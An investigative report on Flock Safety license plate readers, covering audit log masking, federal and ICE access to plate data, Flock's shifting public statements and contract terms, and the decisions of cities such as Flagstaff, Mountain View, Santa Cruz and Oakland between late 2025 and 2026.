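In late 2025, the website HaveIBeenFlocked put search logs online, where anyone could look them up by plate, agency or officer. It had collected them from public records releases, and some police departments had forgotten to remove the plates. The site said it had data on more than 2.3 million plates, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*.

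Flock threatened the site through its web hosts and changed the logs. In *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, a December 9 email to police, Colwell (2025) listed the fields that Flock would remove from network audits "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". He also suggested that departments consider moving temporarily from National Lookup to statewide lookup. He was concerned about the release of logs rather than immigration searches, but the move would also have protected cities from many of those searches.

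Houston HIDTA's *Law Enforcement Flock Information Published* (2025), a bulletin from a Houston-area police intelligence center, similarly warned that suspects could find out they were under investigation and retaliate. It advised officers to make their reasons for searches "as vague as permissible (e.g., 'Investigation')". 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* pointed out that the bulletin offered no evidence of retaliation.

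Even without a risk of retaliation, there is a privacy case for masking. Officers had pasted names, birth dates and criminal histories into the reason field, and Flock's software had copied them to thousands of agencies. Van Pelt, who runs HaveIBeenFlocked, described a leaked 157-page report on an active murder investigation. Hiding plates also protects the people police searched for, some of whom had presumably done nothing wrong. Van Pelt proposed limiting how much an officer can type, which would have stopped the pasted reports without hiding who ran a search.

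Colwell planned the changes for January 31, 2026. But one police department said that they took effect on December 11, according to van Pelt (2025), in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The logs that followed didn't entirely match his email:

| Field in the network audit | Colwell's email | Later logs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching agency and date | Kept | Present |
| Offense type | Added | Present |
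| Search identifier | Added | Present |
| Officer's name | Removed | Absent |
| Plate and vehicle description | Removed | Absent |
| Typed reason | Removed | Still present in March 2026 |
| Number of devices searched | Not mentioned | Gone after February 9, 2026 |

The typed reason matters most for immigration searches, because 404 Media used that field to find the searches of May 2025. A day after Colwell's email, Thomas wrote that reasons would stay in network audits, and the logs do still include them. Shaker Heights' log for March 28, 2026, contains searches by Cleveland police with the typed reason "No Kings protest", according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland wants to keep using Flock license plate readers amid growing scrutiny*.

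The loss of names and plates is worse for detecting other abuses. In Joplin, Missouri, a police officer lost his job after an investigation into suspected stalking through Flock. Van Pelt writes in *Sunlight for the Surveillers* that members of the public spotted the pattern in published logs after the department had missed it for fourteen months. Without names and plates, an outside reader can't see that one officer keeps looking up the same car, or that a federal agent has borrowed a login. A city that finds a suspicious entry now has to give the identifier to the searching agency and rely on the agency it suspects for an answer.

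Flock had described its logs as permanent, and in September 2025 it promised that agencies could trace "who accessed what information, when, and why". The masking of log entries also covered older searches, including some from 2024. A city can still see which department ran a search and usually some kind of reason, but not which officer ran it or which car they searched for.

An entry that van Pelt published from a masked log records a search by the US Postal Inspection Service across 3,241 networks on November 17, 2025. Either thousands of agencies had agreed to one-to-one sharing with postal inspectors, or Flock's August limit on federal accounts had a gap. A gap seems more likely, because the log classes the search as a "lookup", which HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026) interprets as a statewide or national search. The entry also gives the number of devices, 54,164. HaveIBeenFlocked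 has not found device counts in any log since February 9.

Police departments can withhold more search information than Flock does. Since October 2025, they have been able to omit the reason and case number from the search audits they publish through Flock's transparency portal. Thomas (2025) announced the change in *Policy Pulse*. El Cajon, California, went further in February 2026, when it answered a records request by releasing 46,371 of its own searches with every reason and plate blacked out.

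### The login notice

In February 2026, Flock added a notice that every police user sees after logging in. Users have to acknowledge that they can't run immigration-related searches in certain states or searches to enforce abortion bans in others.

The notice addresses a real misunderstanding, though it doesn't block any searches. A police lieutenant in Twin Falls, Idaho, said that officers in California or Arizona who search his city's cameras have to follow their own state's laws, according to *Immigration searches were conducted on Twin Falls Flock network* (Termite, 2026). Many officers probably assume the same. The notice makes it harder for an officer who searches Illinois cameras for ICE to claim ignorance. A Flock spokesperson told Signal Cleveland that officers who enter misleading reasons could violate their own agencies' policies and lose their jobs. That leaves enforcement to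 the searching officer's department, which in some states has an agreement to work with ICE.

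## The January 2026 reports and the company's statement that it does not work with ICE

Flock had removed federal agencies from its statewide and national lookups in August 2025, but the headlines of January 2026 still gave the impression that ICE had access to the system. Dodds's article for The Independent, *Inside the AI police tech firm*, ran under a headline about data "being fed to ICE". When Dodds sent Flock detailed questions, a spokesperson replied, "Feel free to see our website." By then the website had a page called *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?*, first published on January 6, which began with the word "No". Dodds and Flock were mostly describing different things, because much of the access in that winter's reports dated from 2024 and 2025, and local police ran most of the newer searches.

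### What the reports described

As far as the published records show, DHS agencies had lost their own access months earlier. The CBP and HSI pilots, which Dodds described, had ended by late August 2025. *ICE Taps into School Security Cameras to Aid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* (2026), a February investigation by the education news site The 74, found another case. In May 2025, an administrative assistant to the police chief of a school district northeast of Houston gave the Border Patrol access to the district's plate readers.

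On January 30, Mountain View, California, disclosed even earlier access. Federal agencies had searched data from the city's first camera in 2024, according to *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (City of Mountain View, 2026). *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data* (Hassan, 2026) dates the searches to August through November. The agencies gained access through a nationwide setting and included ATF, the Air Force and the inspector general of the General Services Administration, according to *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (Berkeley Police Accountability Board, 2026). None of the three is part of DHS. They could still have been helping with an immigration case, as the ATF analyst in Richmond did, but the Mountain View disclosure is weak evidence of access by ICE.

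Florida's wildlife police were still searching Flock cameras on ICE's behalf in January 2026, according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. The news site The 74 examined a month of searches, from December 2025 to early January, of the eight Flock cameras in the school district of Alvin, south of Houston. More than 3,100 police agencies searched the cameras over 733,000 times, and 30 of those agencies gave immigration-related reasons 620 times. That is about one search in 1,200, though the count leaves out any immigration-related searches that officers did not label as such.

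Some of the January 2026 reports were about plate readers in general. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a January 29 Washington Post article about the tools ICE was using in Minnesota and elsewhere, including plate readers. It also lists a map of more than 40 plate readers in southern California that immigration agencies are believed to use. A report that ICE tracked someone by license plate therefore isn't proof that the data came from Flock.

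In January 2026, a city had good reason to check which police departments could search its cameras, but little reason to fear that ICE would log in and search them itself.

### How Flock's answer changed

Flock has rewritten its ICE page at least twice. Copies from three dates differ on several points:

| | January 27, 2026 | Around March 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock denies working with | ICE and all other DHS agencies | ICE and all other DHS agencies | ICE |
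| Flock denies having a contract with | ICE and all other DHS agencies | ICE and all other DHS agencies | ICE |
| Exception to "no direct access" | None | Local agencies "expressly and deliberately allow it" | Same as in March |
| Past federal pilots | Missing | Full list with dates | Full list with dates |
| Current federal customers | Missing | National parks, veterans' hospitals, military bases | Same as in March |
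| Exception for disclosures the law requires | Included | Missing | Missing |

The page still has its original publication date of January 6, which makes it look as if the list of pilots was there from the start, but the list was not there on January 27. At that point, the page's answer to whether Flock shared data with ICE was "No", with no mention that HSI, a part of ICE, had used Flock the year before. Langley had disclosed the HSI pilot in August 2025, so Flock wasn't hiding it, but the company was now sending reporters to this page.

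In January, Flock Safety also assured customers that all sharing relationships were "explicitly configured and visible to the customer". Flock had removed that sentence by March. In the meantime, Mountain View announced that it had found data sharing it had not known about. Flock may have cut the sentence because of the announcement or only as part of a long rewrite.

The March version was better because it included the dates cities needed to check their own logs and the fact that some federal agencies were still customers.

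The October version is harder to judge because Flock Safety narrowed its denial from all of DHS to ICE and gave no reason. The federal customers it names don't explain the change, since parks, veterans' hospitals and military bases belong to other departments. On October 7, Flock announced that CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, had authorized it to issue official identifiers for software flaws. The change may be innocent, since a company with that role could hardly say that it works with no part of DHS. But this is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why Flock also stopped denying that it had contracts with other DHS agencies.

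The change doesn't prove that CBP has an account again, but the page no longer contains a denial that covers CBP, which had far wider access than HSI is known to have used. A city that wants such a denial could ask Flock whether any part of DHS has an account, paid or unpaid.

### No contract and no direct access

Flock's claim that it has no contract with ICE is probably true. *Understanding ICE Surveillance*, a June 2026 policy brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School, says ICE "recently contracted with Flock Safety", but other accounts contradict it. Two months later, the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* reported that Flock bars ICE from contracts for its data.

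The Washington Examiner also reported that state or local police departments in over 2,300 jurisdictions have formally agreed to cooperate with ICE. If such a department is also a Flock customer, its officers have a Flock login and a formal reason to help ICE, so ICE may not need a contract with Flock. Flock's denial covers its own dealings with ICE but not its customers' dealings, which are the source of the searches.

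The claim about "direct access" also doesn't cover searches that local officers run for ICE, or hotlists. Police across the country use a hotlist that targets immigrants on ICE's behalf, according to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026). A match alerts local police, who can then call ICE.

Since March, Flock has also contradicted itself about whether ICE can get direct access. It says at the top of the page that ICE has none "unless" local agencies allow it, but further down that ICE "cannot directly access" the cameras at all. The exception is pointless if ICE has no account and Flock won't give it one, because no local agency could then share with it. But if a local agency can let ICE in, "cannot" is wrong. A city should assume the exception is real, because Flock added it to a denial that had been absolute.

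### Who controls sharing

Flock's main defense is that customers control who sees their data. In November 2025, its spokesperson Holly Beilin made this argument about the Washington police departments that had shared data with the Border Patrol. She told NPR that whether agencies cooperate with federal ones is "entirely up to them" and pointed out that state law allows them to cooperate in criminal cases such as human trafficking (Kaste, 2025).

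She also told NPR, incorrectly, that Flock had never opted an agency into sharing that the agency had not chosen. In a clarification later added to *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* (2025), NPR reported that Flock had told San Diego officials in June that it had mistakenly made their police department's data available to other California departments. Flock blamed a "miscommunication on implementation". The mistake didn't open the data to federal agencies, but a customer's settings can evidently change without the customer choosing it.

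Flock Safety goes further on the ICE page, writing that it has "no ability" to override a customer's decision about working with federal agencies. The list of safeguards on the same page contradicts this. Flock disabled National Lookup for every California agency in March 2025, and in July it revoked all out-of-state sharing in Virginia. Both changes protected data, and the Virginia one followed a new state law, so few cities would object to them. But they show that Flock can switch off sharing for a whole state, so not interfering is a policy that it can change.

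"The customer" is also a vague term for whoever has the administrator's login. Someone at the Texas school district expressly granted the Border Patrol access, but that person was the police chief's assistant, so it is less clear that the district deliberately decided to let immigration agents track cars near its schools. Flock's software can record that someone approved a request, but not whether a school board or city council would have approved it.

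Flock's claim of "no hidden back-door access" is the easiest to defend. In the technical sense, a back door is a secret way around a system's access controls, and there is no public evidence that Flock built one for ICE. CBP used an ordinary feature. But UWCHR also uses the term for access that a camera's owner had not authorized, which Flock's denial doesn't address.

Under its license plate policy, Flock Safety also designates engineers and other staff who can access customer data to provide support and fix problems. Such access is common for online services, and Flock discloses it. But it means a federal agency could serve a legal order on Flock instead of the city.

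### The federal sharing toggle

In January 2026, Flock gave police administrators one switch that turns off all sharing with federal agencies. Before that, an administrator who wanted to be sure that no federal agency had access had to check a list of sharing partners that could include dozens of names. Flock also says that federal sharing is off by default.

A city that has never approved a federal agency should therefore be protected from federal accounts by default. Flock doesn't explain whether the default also ended arrangements that cities had already approved, and there would be less need for a switch to turn off federal sharing if it had. A city that approved a federal agency in the past therefore shouldn't rely on the default, and someone in its police department has to turn off federal sharing in the settings.

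A city council can't turn off federal sharing itself. It can only instruct the police to do so and then ask for proof, preferably more than once, because an administrator who can turn sharing off can presumably turn it on again. The switch is still an improvement for councils, because a police chief can use a screenshot to show whether federal sharing is off.

The federal sharing switch only affects agencies that Flock classes as federal. If a city turns it off but stays in National Lookup with the immigration filter off, the Florida wildlife police could still search the city's cameras on behalf of ICE, because they are a state agency. To stop that search, the city's administrator would have to leave National Lookup or turn on the filter, which only works if the officer types an honest reason.

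The sheriff's office in Anoka County, Minnesota, which has 10 plate readers, took both precautions. Its spokesperson told Government Technology that it had no sharing agreements with federal agencies and had turned on the filter by the end of January. In a state where Flock doesn't apply the filter automatically, a department that relies on the toggle alone blocks only the route that DHS agencies had mostly stopped using.

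### Whether customers own the data

Flock backs up its claim about control with a claim about ownership, which cities can check against their contracts. Hillsborough, North Carolina, checked its contract in October 2025, when Flock had installed five of the 10 cameras the town had ordered for about $81,500 over two years. Town leaders found language that they thought could let Flock give the town's data to anyone outside it, government agencies included, as long as the company believed in good faith that this was necessary, according to the town's *Hillsborough Cancels Contract for License Plate Reader Cameras* (2025). The commissioners ended the contract after a closed meeting on October 27, and the cameras were gone by December 3.

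The police chief joined the mayor in announcing the decision. They still thought the cameras would have helped solve crimes and find missing people, but they weren't willing to accept the privacy risk.

Hillsborough read the disclosure clause in Flock Safety's July 2025 terms somewhat more broadly than it was written. The clause let Flock disclose data on a good-faith belief only if the disclosure served a listed purpose, such as legal process, contract enforcement, security or an emergency. An informal request from ICE would not have been enough, but a subpoena could have been, and the phrase "emergency situations" left Flock a lot of room for judgment. The clause also didn't require Flock to tell the town about a disclosure.

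Hillsborough left because of what Flock could do under the clause, though there seems to be no public case of the company using it to give data to immigration agents. That was reasonable for a town that had barely started and would lose little by stopping. A city with hundreds of working cameras might prefer to have the clause rewritten. An ACLU letter recommended this to local officials in Massachusetts, according to the Franklin Observer's *ACLU Claims Massive Privacy Threat in Police Cameras*.

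On January 6, 2026, Flock wrote that customers own "every piece of data" its plate readers collect, but its standard terms apparently didn't support that claim. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Trojan Contracts* reports that the December 19, 2025, version of the terms excluded images, a plate reader's main product, from the "Customer Data" that customers owned. It also excluded video and audio.

Flock fixed this on February 16, 2026, by putting the images back into the definition. Van Pelt (2026) compared the two texts in *The Deal has been Altered Further* and found that Flock had expanded its own rights at the same time. The new terms made Flock's license to use customer data perpetual and extended it to improving Flock's products. Flock also dropped its promise in the December terms to strip identifying details from images before using them to train software, and deleted the sentence "Flock does not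 own and shall not sell Customer Data."

Flock Safety replied the next day in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026), writing that it had removed the promise not to sell data because it was redundant. It said the perpetual license was standard in the software industry and argued that, because it serves many customers over time, its right to use data for improvements has to outlast any one contract. That would justify keeping the improvements after a customer leaves, but it doesn't explain why Flock needs continued rights to every plate and location that went into them. The redundancy argument is weak because keeping the sentence would have done Flock no harm, and deleting it predictably alarmed customers.

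In April, Stanley warned cities to have a lawyer examine the February terms before signing or renewing. He objected to the license and the missing promise, and also to provisions that expanded Flock's protection from liability, even for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and moved disputes to private arbitration under Georgia law. The terms also made it harder for a city to leave if its council refused to fund the cameras. For a city worried about ICE, these provisions may matter more than the license, because they determine what the city can do after Flock makes a mistake like the one in San Diego.

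Berkeley's civilian police oversight board raised the same problem in March, after reviewing the contract that Flock had proposed to the city. The board acknowledged that under the contract Berkeley owned the data, and Flock couldn't share it unless the contract allowed it or the city authorized it in writing. But the contract capped Flock's liability at the previous 12 months of fees, which the board put at about $65,000 to $80,000 per program, with no exception for a careless setting that gave federal agencies access. The city also couldn't leave early unless it proved a material breach that Flock failed to fix within 30 days.

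The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's objection to the license was narrower than Stanley's, because the license in Berkeley's contract covered only anonymized data. But the license would outlast the contract, and the board argued that plate scans with times and places are easy to link back to a person. The objection is sound if Flock keeps the times and places together. If it keeps only cropped pictures of cars to train its software, the data would be of little use to an immigration agent.

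The board also blamed the unwanted sharing in Mountain View on a contract clause that let Flock make any software update it considered necessary. But in the similar July 2025 terms, the clause doesn't mention sharing and rules out material changes to the contract, so it is hard to read as permission to open a city's cameras to others. Still, the board's proposal is a good one. It would require Flock to get the city's written consent before turning on any feature that affects who can see the data, which would give the toggle some contractual force.

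Flock reversed several of the disputed terms in August 2026. Haley announced that Flock had restored its promise not to sell data and dropped the restriction on customers leaving for budget reasons. The new terms treat unauthorized data sharing by Flock as a breach in itself, so a city would no longer have to argue over whether the contract forbade it. He did not announce any change to the liability cap, and unless the cap changes, a city that proves a breach could recover no more than a year's fees.

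Haley also linked to a "plain-english summary" of the rules on data ownership and use. It should help council members who would otherwise have to rely on Flock's sales staff or its critics, but it probably wouldn't count in a dispute, which the contract would govern. Neither document can exempt Flock from a valid court order. In January, Flock acknowledged on its ICE page that it might have to share data without a customer's permission if the law required it. Flock still has that obligation, although it has since removed the exception from the page.

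## What cities found and decided, December 2025 to March 2026

Before Flock rewrote its contract terms in February 2026, several city councils had voted on whether to keep its cameras. Some dropped Flock after finding unauthorized searches in their own logs, and others did so without finding any. Oakland and San Jose kept their cameras even though nearby cities had found that outsiders could search data they weren't supposed to access.

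### Flagstaff

Flagstaff, Arizona, signed its first Flock contract in June 2024. The renewal cost more than $100,000, so it needed a council vote, and residents petitioned against it. At a council meeting on October 28, 2025, the petitioner, Brendan Trachsel, asked for shorter data storage, no national sharing and fewer partner agencies. City staff and a Flock representative told the council that the city could shut the system down immediately and that Flock couldn't access data without the city's approval, according to the City of Flagstaff's *City Council Special Meeting/Work Session* (2025).

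By December the police had done most of what Trachsel wanted. They had left National Lookup and statewide lookup and cut data storage from 30 days to 14, according to Flagstaff Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Discussion* (2025). They now shared data only with the county sheriff, the university police and tribal partners. A new policy barred sharing for immigration enforcement, and a supervisor had to approve each hotlist. The department said it had found no misuse in more than a year.

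The deputy chief told the council in City of Flagstaff's *City Council Regular Meeting* (2026) that limits on data sharing had made it harder for police to prove or disprove parts of the story in one kidnapping-related case. But the remaining partnerships were enough for police to catch a suspect in a series of car burglaries. The police chief said that reports had mentioned Flock 319 times in a year in ways that helped victims or investigations. That figure counts mentions rather than solved cases, and the deputy chief estimated that the cameras had solved or advanced "dozens" of cases.

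The deputy chief also argued that the cameras created no new personal data, because federal agencies could already look up vehicle registrations. That's wrong, because the cameras record where a car was and when. Registration records identify the car's owner but don't include that information.

In October, five of Flagstaff's seven council members were willing to move the contract forward with more safeguards. On December 16, all seven voted to cancel it, although they agreed that plate readers were useful to police. Khara House pointed to Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had ended its contract after someone deployed cameras there without authorization. David Spence worried about federal legal demands for the data. Mayor Becky Daggett later told NPR that she had first hoped more guardrails would be enough but then realized that residents had lost trust in Flock. The city turned off its 32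 fixed cameras right after the vote, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Flagstaff deactivates all 32 Flock Safety cameras following council vote* (2025).

With both lookups off, a distant police department could no longer search Flagstaff's cameras for ICE, so the technical case for leaving was weaker in December than in September. The city still faced the risks of a court order and of the settings failing. Austin Aslan, who had wanted to cancel in October, feared a breakdown that would force the city to share data without warning. Six weeks after the vote, Mountain View, California, disclosed a similar breakdown.

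### Staunton

Staunton, Virginia, left Flock because of an email. The city had only six cameras and didn't report any misuse of them. It was also less exposed than most cities, because Flock had cut off all out-of-state sharing in Virginia in July 2025.

On December 8, 2025, Langley wrote to Flock's police customers that they and the company were "under coordinated attack". He blamed activists who, he said, wanted to "normalize lawlessness" and were using public records requests as a weapon. He also wrote that Flock had never been hacked and had never shared or resold customers' data, according to Cville Country, a local news site. The claim about sharing seemed to conflict with what Flock told San Diego that June, when it admitted mistakenly opening the city's data to other departments. His complaint about records requests came after many of Flock's customers had learned from such requests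 who was searching their cameras.

Staunton's police chief, Jim Williams, answered Langley's email on December 12. Williams, who had been a police officer there for 41 years, told Langley that he did not feel under attack. He wrote that the residents asking questions were worried that police could be watching private citizens, and he called their efforts "democracy in action", according to Graham, in *Staunton to cancel Flock Safety camera contract, citing issues with ideology of CEO*. On December 19, according to the car news site Carscoops, the city announced that it would end the contract. Graham and Cville Country both date Langley's email to December 8, and Stanley (2026), in *Flock CEO Goes Ballistic on Critics*, also places it in December, though NPR's account seems to put it in October.

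Graham reported in *Staunton Police Chief* that Williams later attributed the decision to a disagreement in philosophy with Langley rather than to the protests. A resident who had campaigned against the cameras credited the campaign. Both explanations are plausible, because the email insulted the people who had been filling council meetings. The city still credited the cameras with "numerous successes", so its decision had more to do with how Flock answered critics than with ICE's access to data.

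Nearby Charlottesville announced the removal of its 10 cameras the same week. It had left the national network in June over immigration concerns, and its one-year pilot had expired in October. Staunton's cameras were still up nearly eight weeks after the cancellation, according to Augusta Free Press' *Not so fast*, and Flock missed an appointment to remove them.

### Santa Cruz

Santa Cruz, California, had eight Flock cameras. On November 18, 2025, Police Chief Bernie Escalante told the council that Flock had disclosed a violation of state law. Flock's national search tool had let police outside California search data from agencies in the state, apparently including Santa Cruz. Escalante said he had no evidence that any outside agency had obtained the city's data, according to Lookout Santa Cruz. Police in neighboring Capitola acknowledged that outside agencies had searched their data on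 behalf of immigration officials between 2024 and early 2025.

Flock said it had fixed the problem months earlier. Escalante said the company had turned off the national tool in California, ended agencies' permission to share across state lines and added filters for immigration searches. Santa Cruz nevertheless withdrew from statewide lookup while it reviewed the contract. Other California departments now had to request data case by case, and the city began drafting a rule requiring them to promise in writing to follow its limits.

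Those fixes dealt with out-of-state police. Council member Susie O'Hara told NPR, in the story that Michigan Public republished, that the city's audits then found searches by California departments that appeared to be about immigration. State law lets California departments share data with one another, so the fixes did not stop a California officer from searching on ICE's behalf. A new residents' group, Get the Flock Out, examined state agencies' searches from June to October 2025, and KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, credited the group with swaying the decision.

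On January 7, 2026, an ICE agent killed Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis. O'Hara said the killing convinced her that the city should have no part in the system. Six days after the killing, the council voted 6–1 to end the contract. The members who proposed ending it cited tensions with ICE and Flock's weak response to the breaches, according to Santa Cruz Local (2026), but the council left open the possibility of a replacement. That is consistent with the members' account that they had lost faith in Flock, though switching vendors would not resolve what other California police do with shared data.

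### Mountain View

Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, had tried to prevent unwanted sharing from the start. When it approved a Flock pilot in May 2024, it required police to authorize each outside agency before that agency could search the data. Police authorized about 75 California agencies. The first camera went live on August 14, 2024, and the thirtieth went up in January 2026.

In July 2025, a local newspaper, the Mountain View Voice (2026), requested the search records. The police had mostly been auditing their own officers, though the newspaper reported that they had also checked outside access at "random intervals" and found nothing wrong. Partly because of the request, the police ran a network audit, which lists outsiders' searches, and discovered that both lookup settings had been on without their knowledge.

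| | National setting | Statewide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras open to search | 1 | 29 of 30 |
| Period | August 14 to November 2024 | August 2024 to January 5, 2026 |
| Unapproved searchers | Out-of-state police and at least six federal offices | More than 250 California agencies |
| Rules broken | State law and city policy | City policy |

The City of Mountain View listed the federal offices as ATF in Kentucky and Nashville, Air Force bases in Virginia and Ohio, the inspector general of the General Services Administration, and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area in Nevada. ICE was not among them. Flock's later list of federal pilots helps explain why, since ATF's Louisville and Nashville offices had trial accounts that fall, while HSI and CBP only began their trials in spring 2025. An out-of-state police department could still have searched on ICE's behalf during those months. The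 released records don't show whether any did, because the city's police blacked out the reasons for the searches.

The statewide setting exposed far more data. The newspaper counted roughly 600,000 searches by unapproved agencies from December 2024 through December 2025, or about 1,500 a day. Very few of those officers were probably interested in Mountain View. A statewide search covers every participating network in California, so a San Diego officer's search for a stolen truck was logged in Mountain View too. The count shows how open the data was, not how many residents police were tracking. The thirtieth camera seems to have been unaffected only because it was installed on January 16, eleven days after the police turned the setting off.

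Police Chief Mike Canfield said no search had "jumped off the page" in an early review. He had not finished checking for terms such as "ICE" and "immigration" when the newspaper published its story.

Mountain View's list of approved agencies included the police department of El Cajon, near San Diego, which ran about 7,000 searches of Mountain View's data in the same period. California's attorney general had sued El Cajon in October for sharing plate data with other states. Mountain View cut off El Cajon's access on January 30, after a reporter asked about it.

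#### Who turned the settings on

Mountain View said in its January 30 statement that Flock had turned on the national setting, and called the incident "a system failure on Flock Safety's part". A Flock spokeswoman said that settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026).

Canfield's report to the council three weeks later was more cautious. It said an administrator could switch either lookup on or off with a "single click", but Flock could not tell the police how they had been turned on because the relevant logs didn't exist in 2024. Flock also couldn't say how the national setting had been turned off that November, or whether the federal searches had returned any of the city's data. The police said nobody from Flock had mentioned either lookup during setup or training.

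The timing supports the city's version. Both settings were on from the day the first camera went live, which suggests that someone chose them during installation or that they were defaults. An officer is unlikely to have turned them on by accident months later. The national setting was later turned off when apparently nobody in charge at the police department knew it existed. This suggests that Flock's staff turned it off, although a department employee could have changed the setting without understanding it. Either way, the police could have found the statewide setting by looking at the administrator's page, but they took 17 months to do so.

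#### The shutdown and the vote

On February 2, Canfield turned off all 30 cameras. In *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield*, Canfield (2026) wrote, "I personally no longer have confidence in this particular vendor." He apologized for giving residents assurances about Flock's system that turned out to be wrong. According to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news service, Flock's spokesperson replied that the company was working through the city's concerns and looked forward to "resuming our successful partnership", but did not say whether unauthorized access had occurred.

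Canfield supported plate readers in general, calling them "an essential tool." He told the council that they had helped in 87 commercial burglary, 65 car burglary and 42 home burglary cases, and had helped police identify or arrest 41 suspects. The city had paid Flock $154,650. The case figures don't show how many cases would have gone unsolved without the cameras, because "helped" could mean anything from a minor detail to the decisive lead. Shared plate data also contributed to the rescue of a kidnapping victim in San Jose.

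Mountain View's council voted unanimously on February 24 to end its contract with Flock, and a few members said they didn't want plate readers from any other company either. Council member Chris Clark suggested letting police keep searching other cities' cameras through Flock while having none of their own, which would have let the city keep benefiting from a network it considered unsafe for its own residents. His colleagues rejected the idea, the Mountain View Voice reported.

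Flock blamed such departures on misinformation. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said claims about Flock sharing data with ICE or CBP were false, according to KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts*. But Mountain View's mayor, Emily Ann Ramos, was relying on her own police department's audit when she said the council no longer trusted Flock's safeguards to keep data from ICE. Lewbel did not answer KTVU's direct questions about how the mistake had happened.

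### What Flock told California agencies

The day after Mountain View's shutdown, Chris Colwell, the Flock executive who had announced the masking of audit logs, emailed police across California. In the email, which Palo Alto published, Flock Safety (2026) admitted that "out-of-state sharing occurred in some communities in California" and that better instructions and controls would have helped customers obey the law. The email didn't mention Mountain View or explain how the sharing had happened.

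Colwell then listed what had changed. Flock had disabled National Lookup for all California agencies in March 2025. In June it had stopped out-of-state agencies from setting up sharing with California agencies and, "with customer consent", had revoked any remaining one-to-one sharing. He also mentioned the search filters and the new offense menu. He wrote that California agencies could no longer set up sharing with federal or out-of-state agencies, "either deliberately or by mistake", and that Flock could not enable such sharing itself.

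That last promise is the most valuable in the email because it covers mistakes by Flock as well as by the police. It would have prevented the federal searches in Mountain View but not the 600,000 searches by California agencies, and the email never mentions statewide lookup. Colwell also claimed that sharing settings and every instance of sharing were "fully visible at all times" to each agency. Mountain View's police could have seen the settings, but Flock had been unable to tell them who had changed the settings or whether the searches had returned data.

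#### When out-of-state sharing ended

Flock's email dates the end of the remaining one-to-one shares to June 2025, but its website reportedly dates it to November 2025. The later date fits the evidence better, at least for some agencies. On October 3, 2025, California's attorney general sued El Cajon, alleging that the city was sharing Flock data with police in at least 26 other states, according to Bloomberg Law's *License Plate Data Sharing Prompts California to Sue City* (2025). El Cajon couldn't have been doing that in October if Flock had ended every such share in June.

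The phrase "with customer consent" probably explains the difference in dates. In June, Flock could have revoked shares only for departments that agreed, and El Cajon was openly resisting the state's reading of the law. Flock might then have revoked the remaining shares in November, which would make both dates accurate for different customers. However, nothing in Colwell's email suggests that any shares remained after June.

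Some out-of-state sharing may have continued even after November. In March 2026, van Pelt wrote in *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed* that public sharing lists for agencies including San Francisco and Piedmont still named agencies outside California. These lists can be out of date, so they don't prove that those agencies could still search. But the email promised that nobody could create new out-of-state sharing, and a California department that wants to be sure about old arrangements has to check its own list.

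The dates for National Lookup are easier to reconcile. Santa Cruz's chief said Flock had told the city the violations stopped on February 11, 2025, about a month before the statewide shutdown described in Colwell's email. Flock may have closed the tool in stages.

#### Flock accepts responsibility

Flock went further on March 2, after an audit in Ventura County found that out-of-state and federal agencies could search data there in 2025. The audit found 299 searches whose stated reasons referred to immigration enforcement, about 0.08% of the total, according to Edhat's *Oxnard police suspend Flock license-plate readers*. The sheriff's office could not determine whether any of those searches had returned data.

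Flock Safety said in *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026) that it "takes full accountability" for the situation regardless of the cause. It acknowledged that in some cases it could not determine the cause because of gaps in its logs, and said it now permanently logs every change to sharing settings. This is an improvement because, if the same thing happens again, a city and Flock should be able to look up who changed the setting instead of blaming each other.

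Van Pelt argued that if Flock can't identify the cause, customers can't have been the only ones in control of their settings. That doesn't quite follow, since a missing log is equally compatible with a careless administrator at a police department. But without a log, Flock had no proof of what its spokeswoman had told Mountain View's local press a month before, that agencies always control their settings. In the March statement, Flock nevertheless repeated that it doesn't share customer data without explicit permission and said this had "always been" true, though it's hard to see who gave that permission in Mountain View.

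### Cities that kept their cameras

Oakland made the opposite decision from Flagstaff on the same day, December 16, 2025. Its council voted 7–1 for a two-year, $2.25 million deal that covers 290 plate readers and adds 40 cameras that can pan and zoom, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission had voted 4–2 against the plan in October over privacy concerns.

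The council's main reason was crime. Police credited plate reader data with 98 arrests and the recovery of 29 guns since July 2024. Oakland had 509 officers, while a study for the city recommended 877. Immigrant business owners were among those who asked for the cameras. One supporter, a Vietnamese immigrant named Tuan Ngo, said that no immigrant had been deported from Oakland because of Flock. He couldn't have known that, because search logs don't record what happens to people after officers find their cars. But he made a reasonable broader point, that immigrants are also victims of robbery and a council that removes the cameras is accountable to them too.

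Oakland added conditions to stop out-of-state agencies from getting its data and required five independent compliance audits over the two years. The audits are the better safeguard, because Mountain View also had rules against outside access but nobody regularly checked whether the system followed them.

San Diego also kept its 500 cameras that December, with more auditing and tighter sharing rules. Its police credited Flock with helping in about 600 investigations and more than 400 arrests, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). They said federal agencies had received data but had not used it for immigration enforcement. Even if that is true, it is a weak defense, because California law bars sharing plate data with federal agencies for any purpose.

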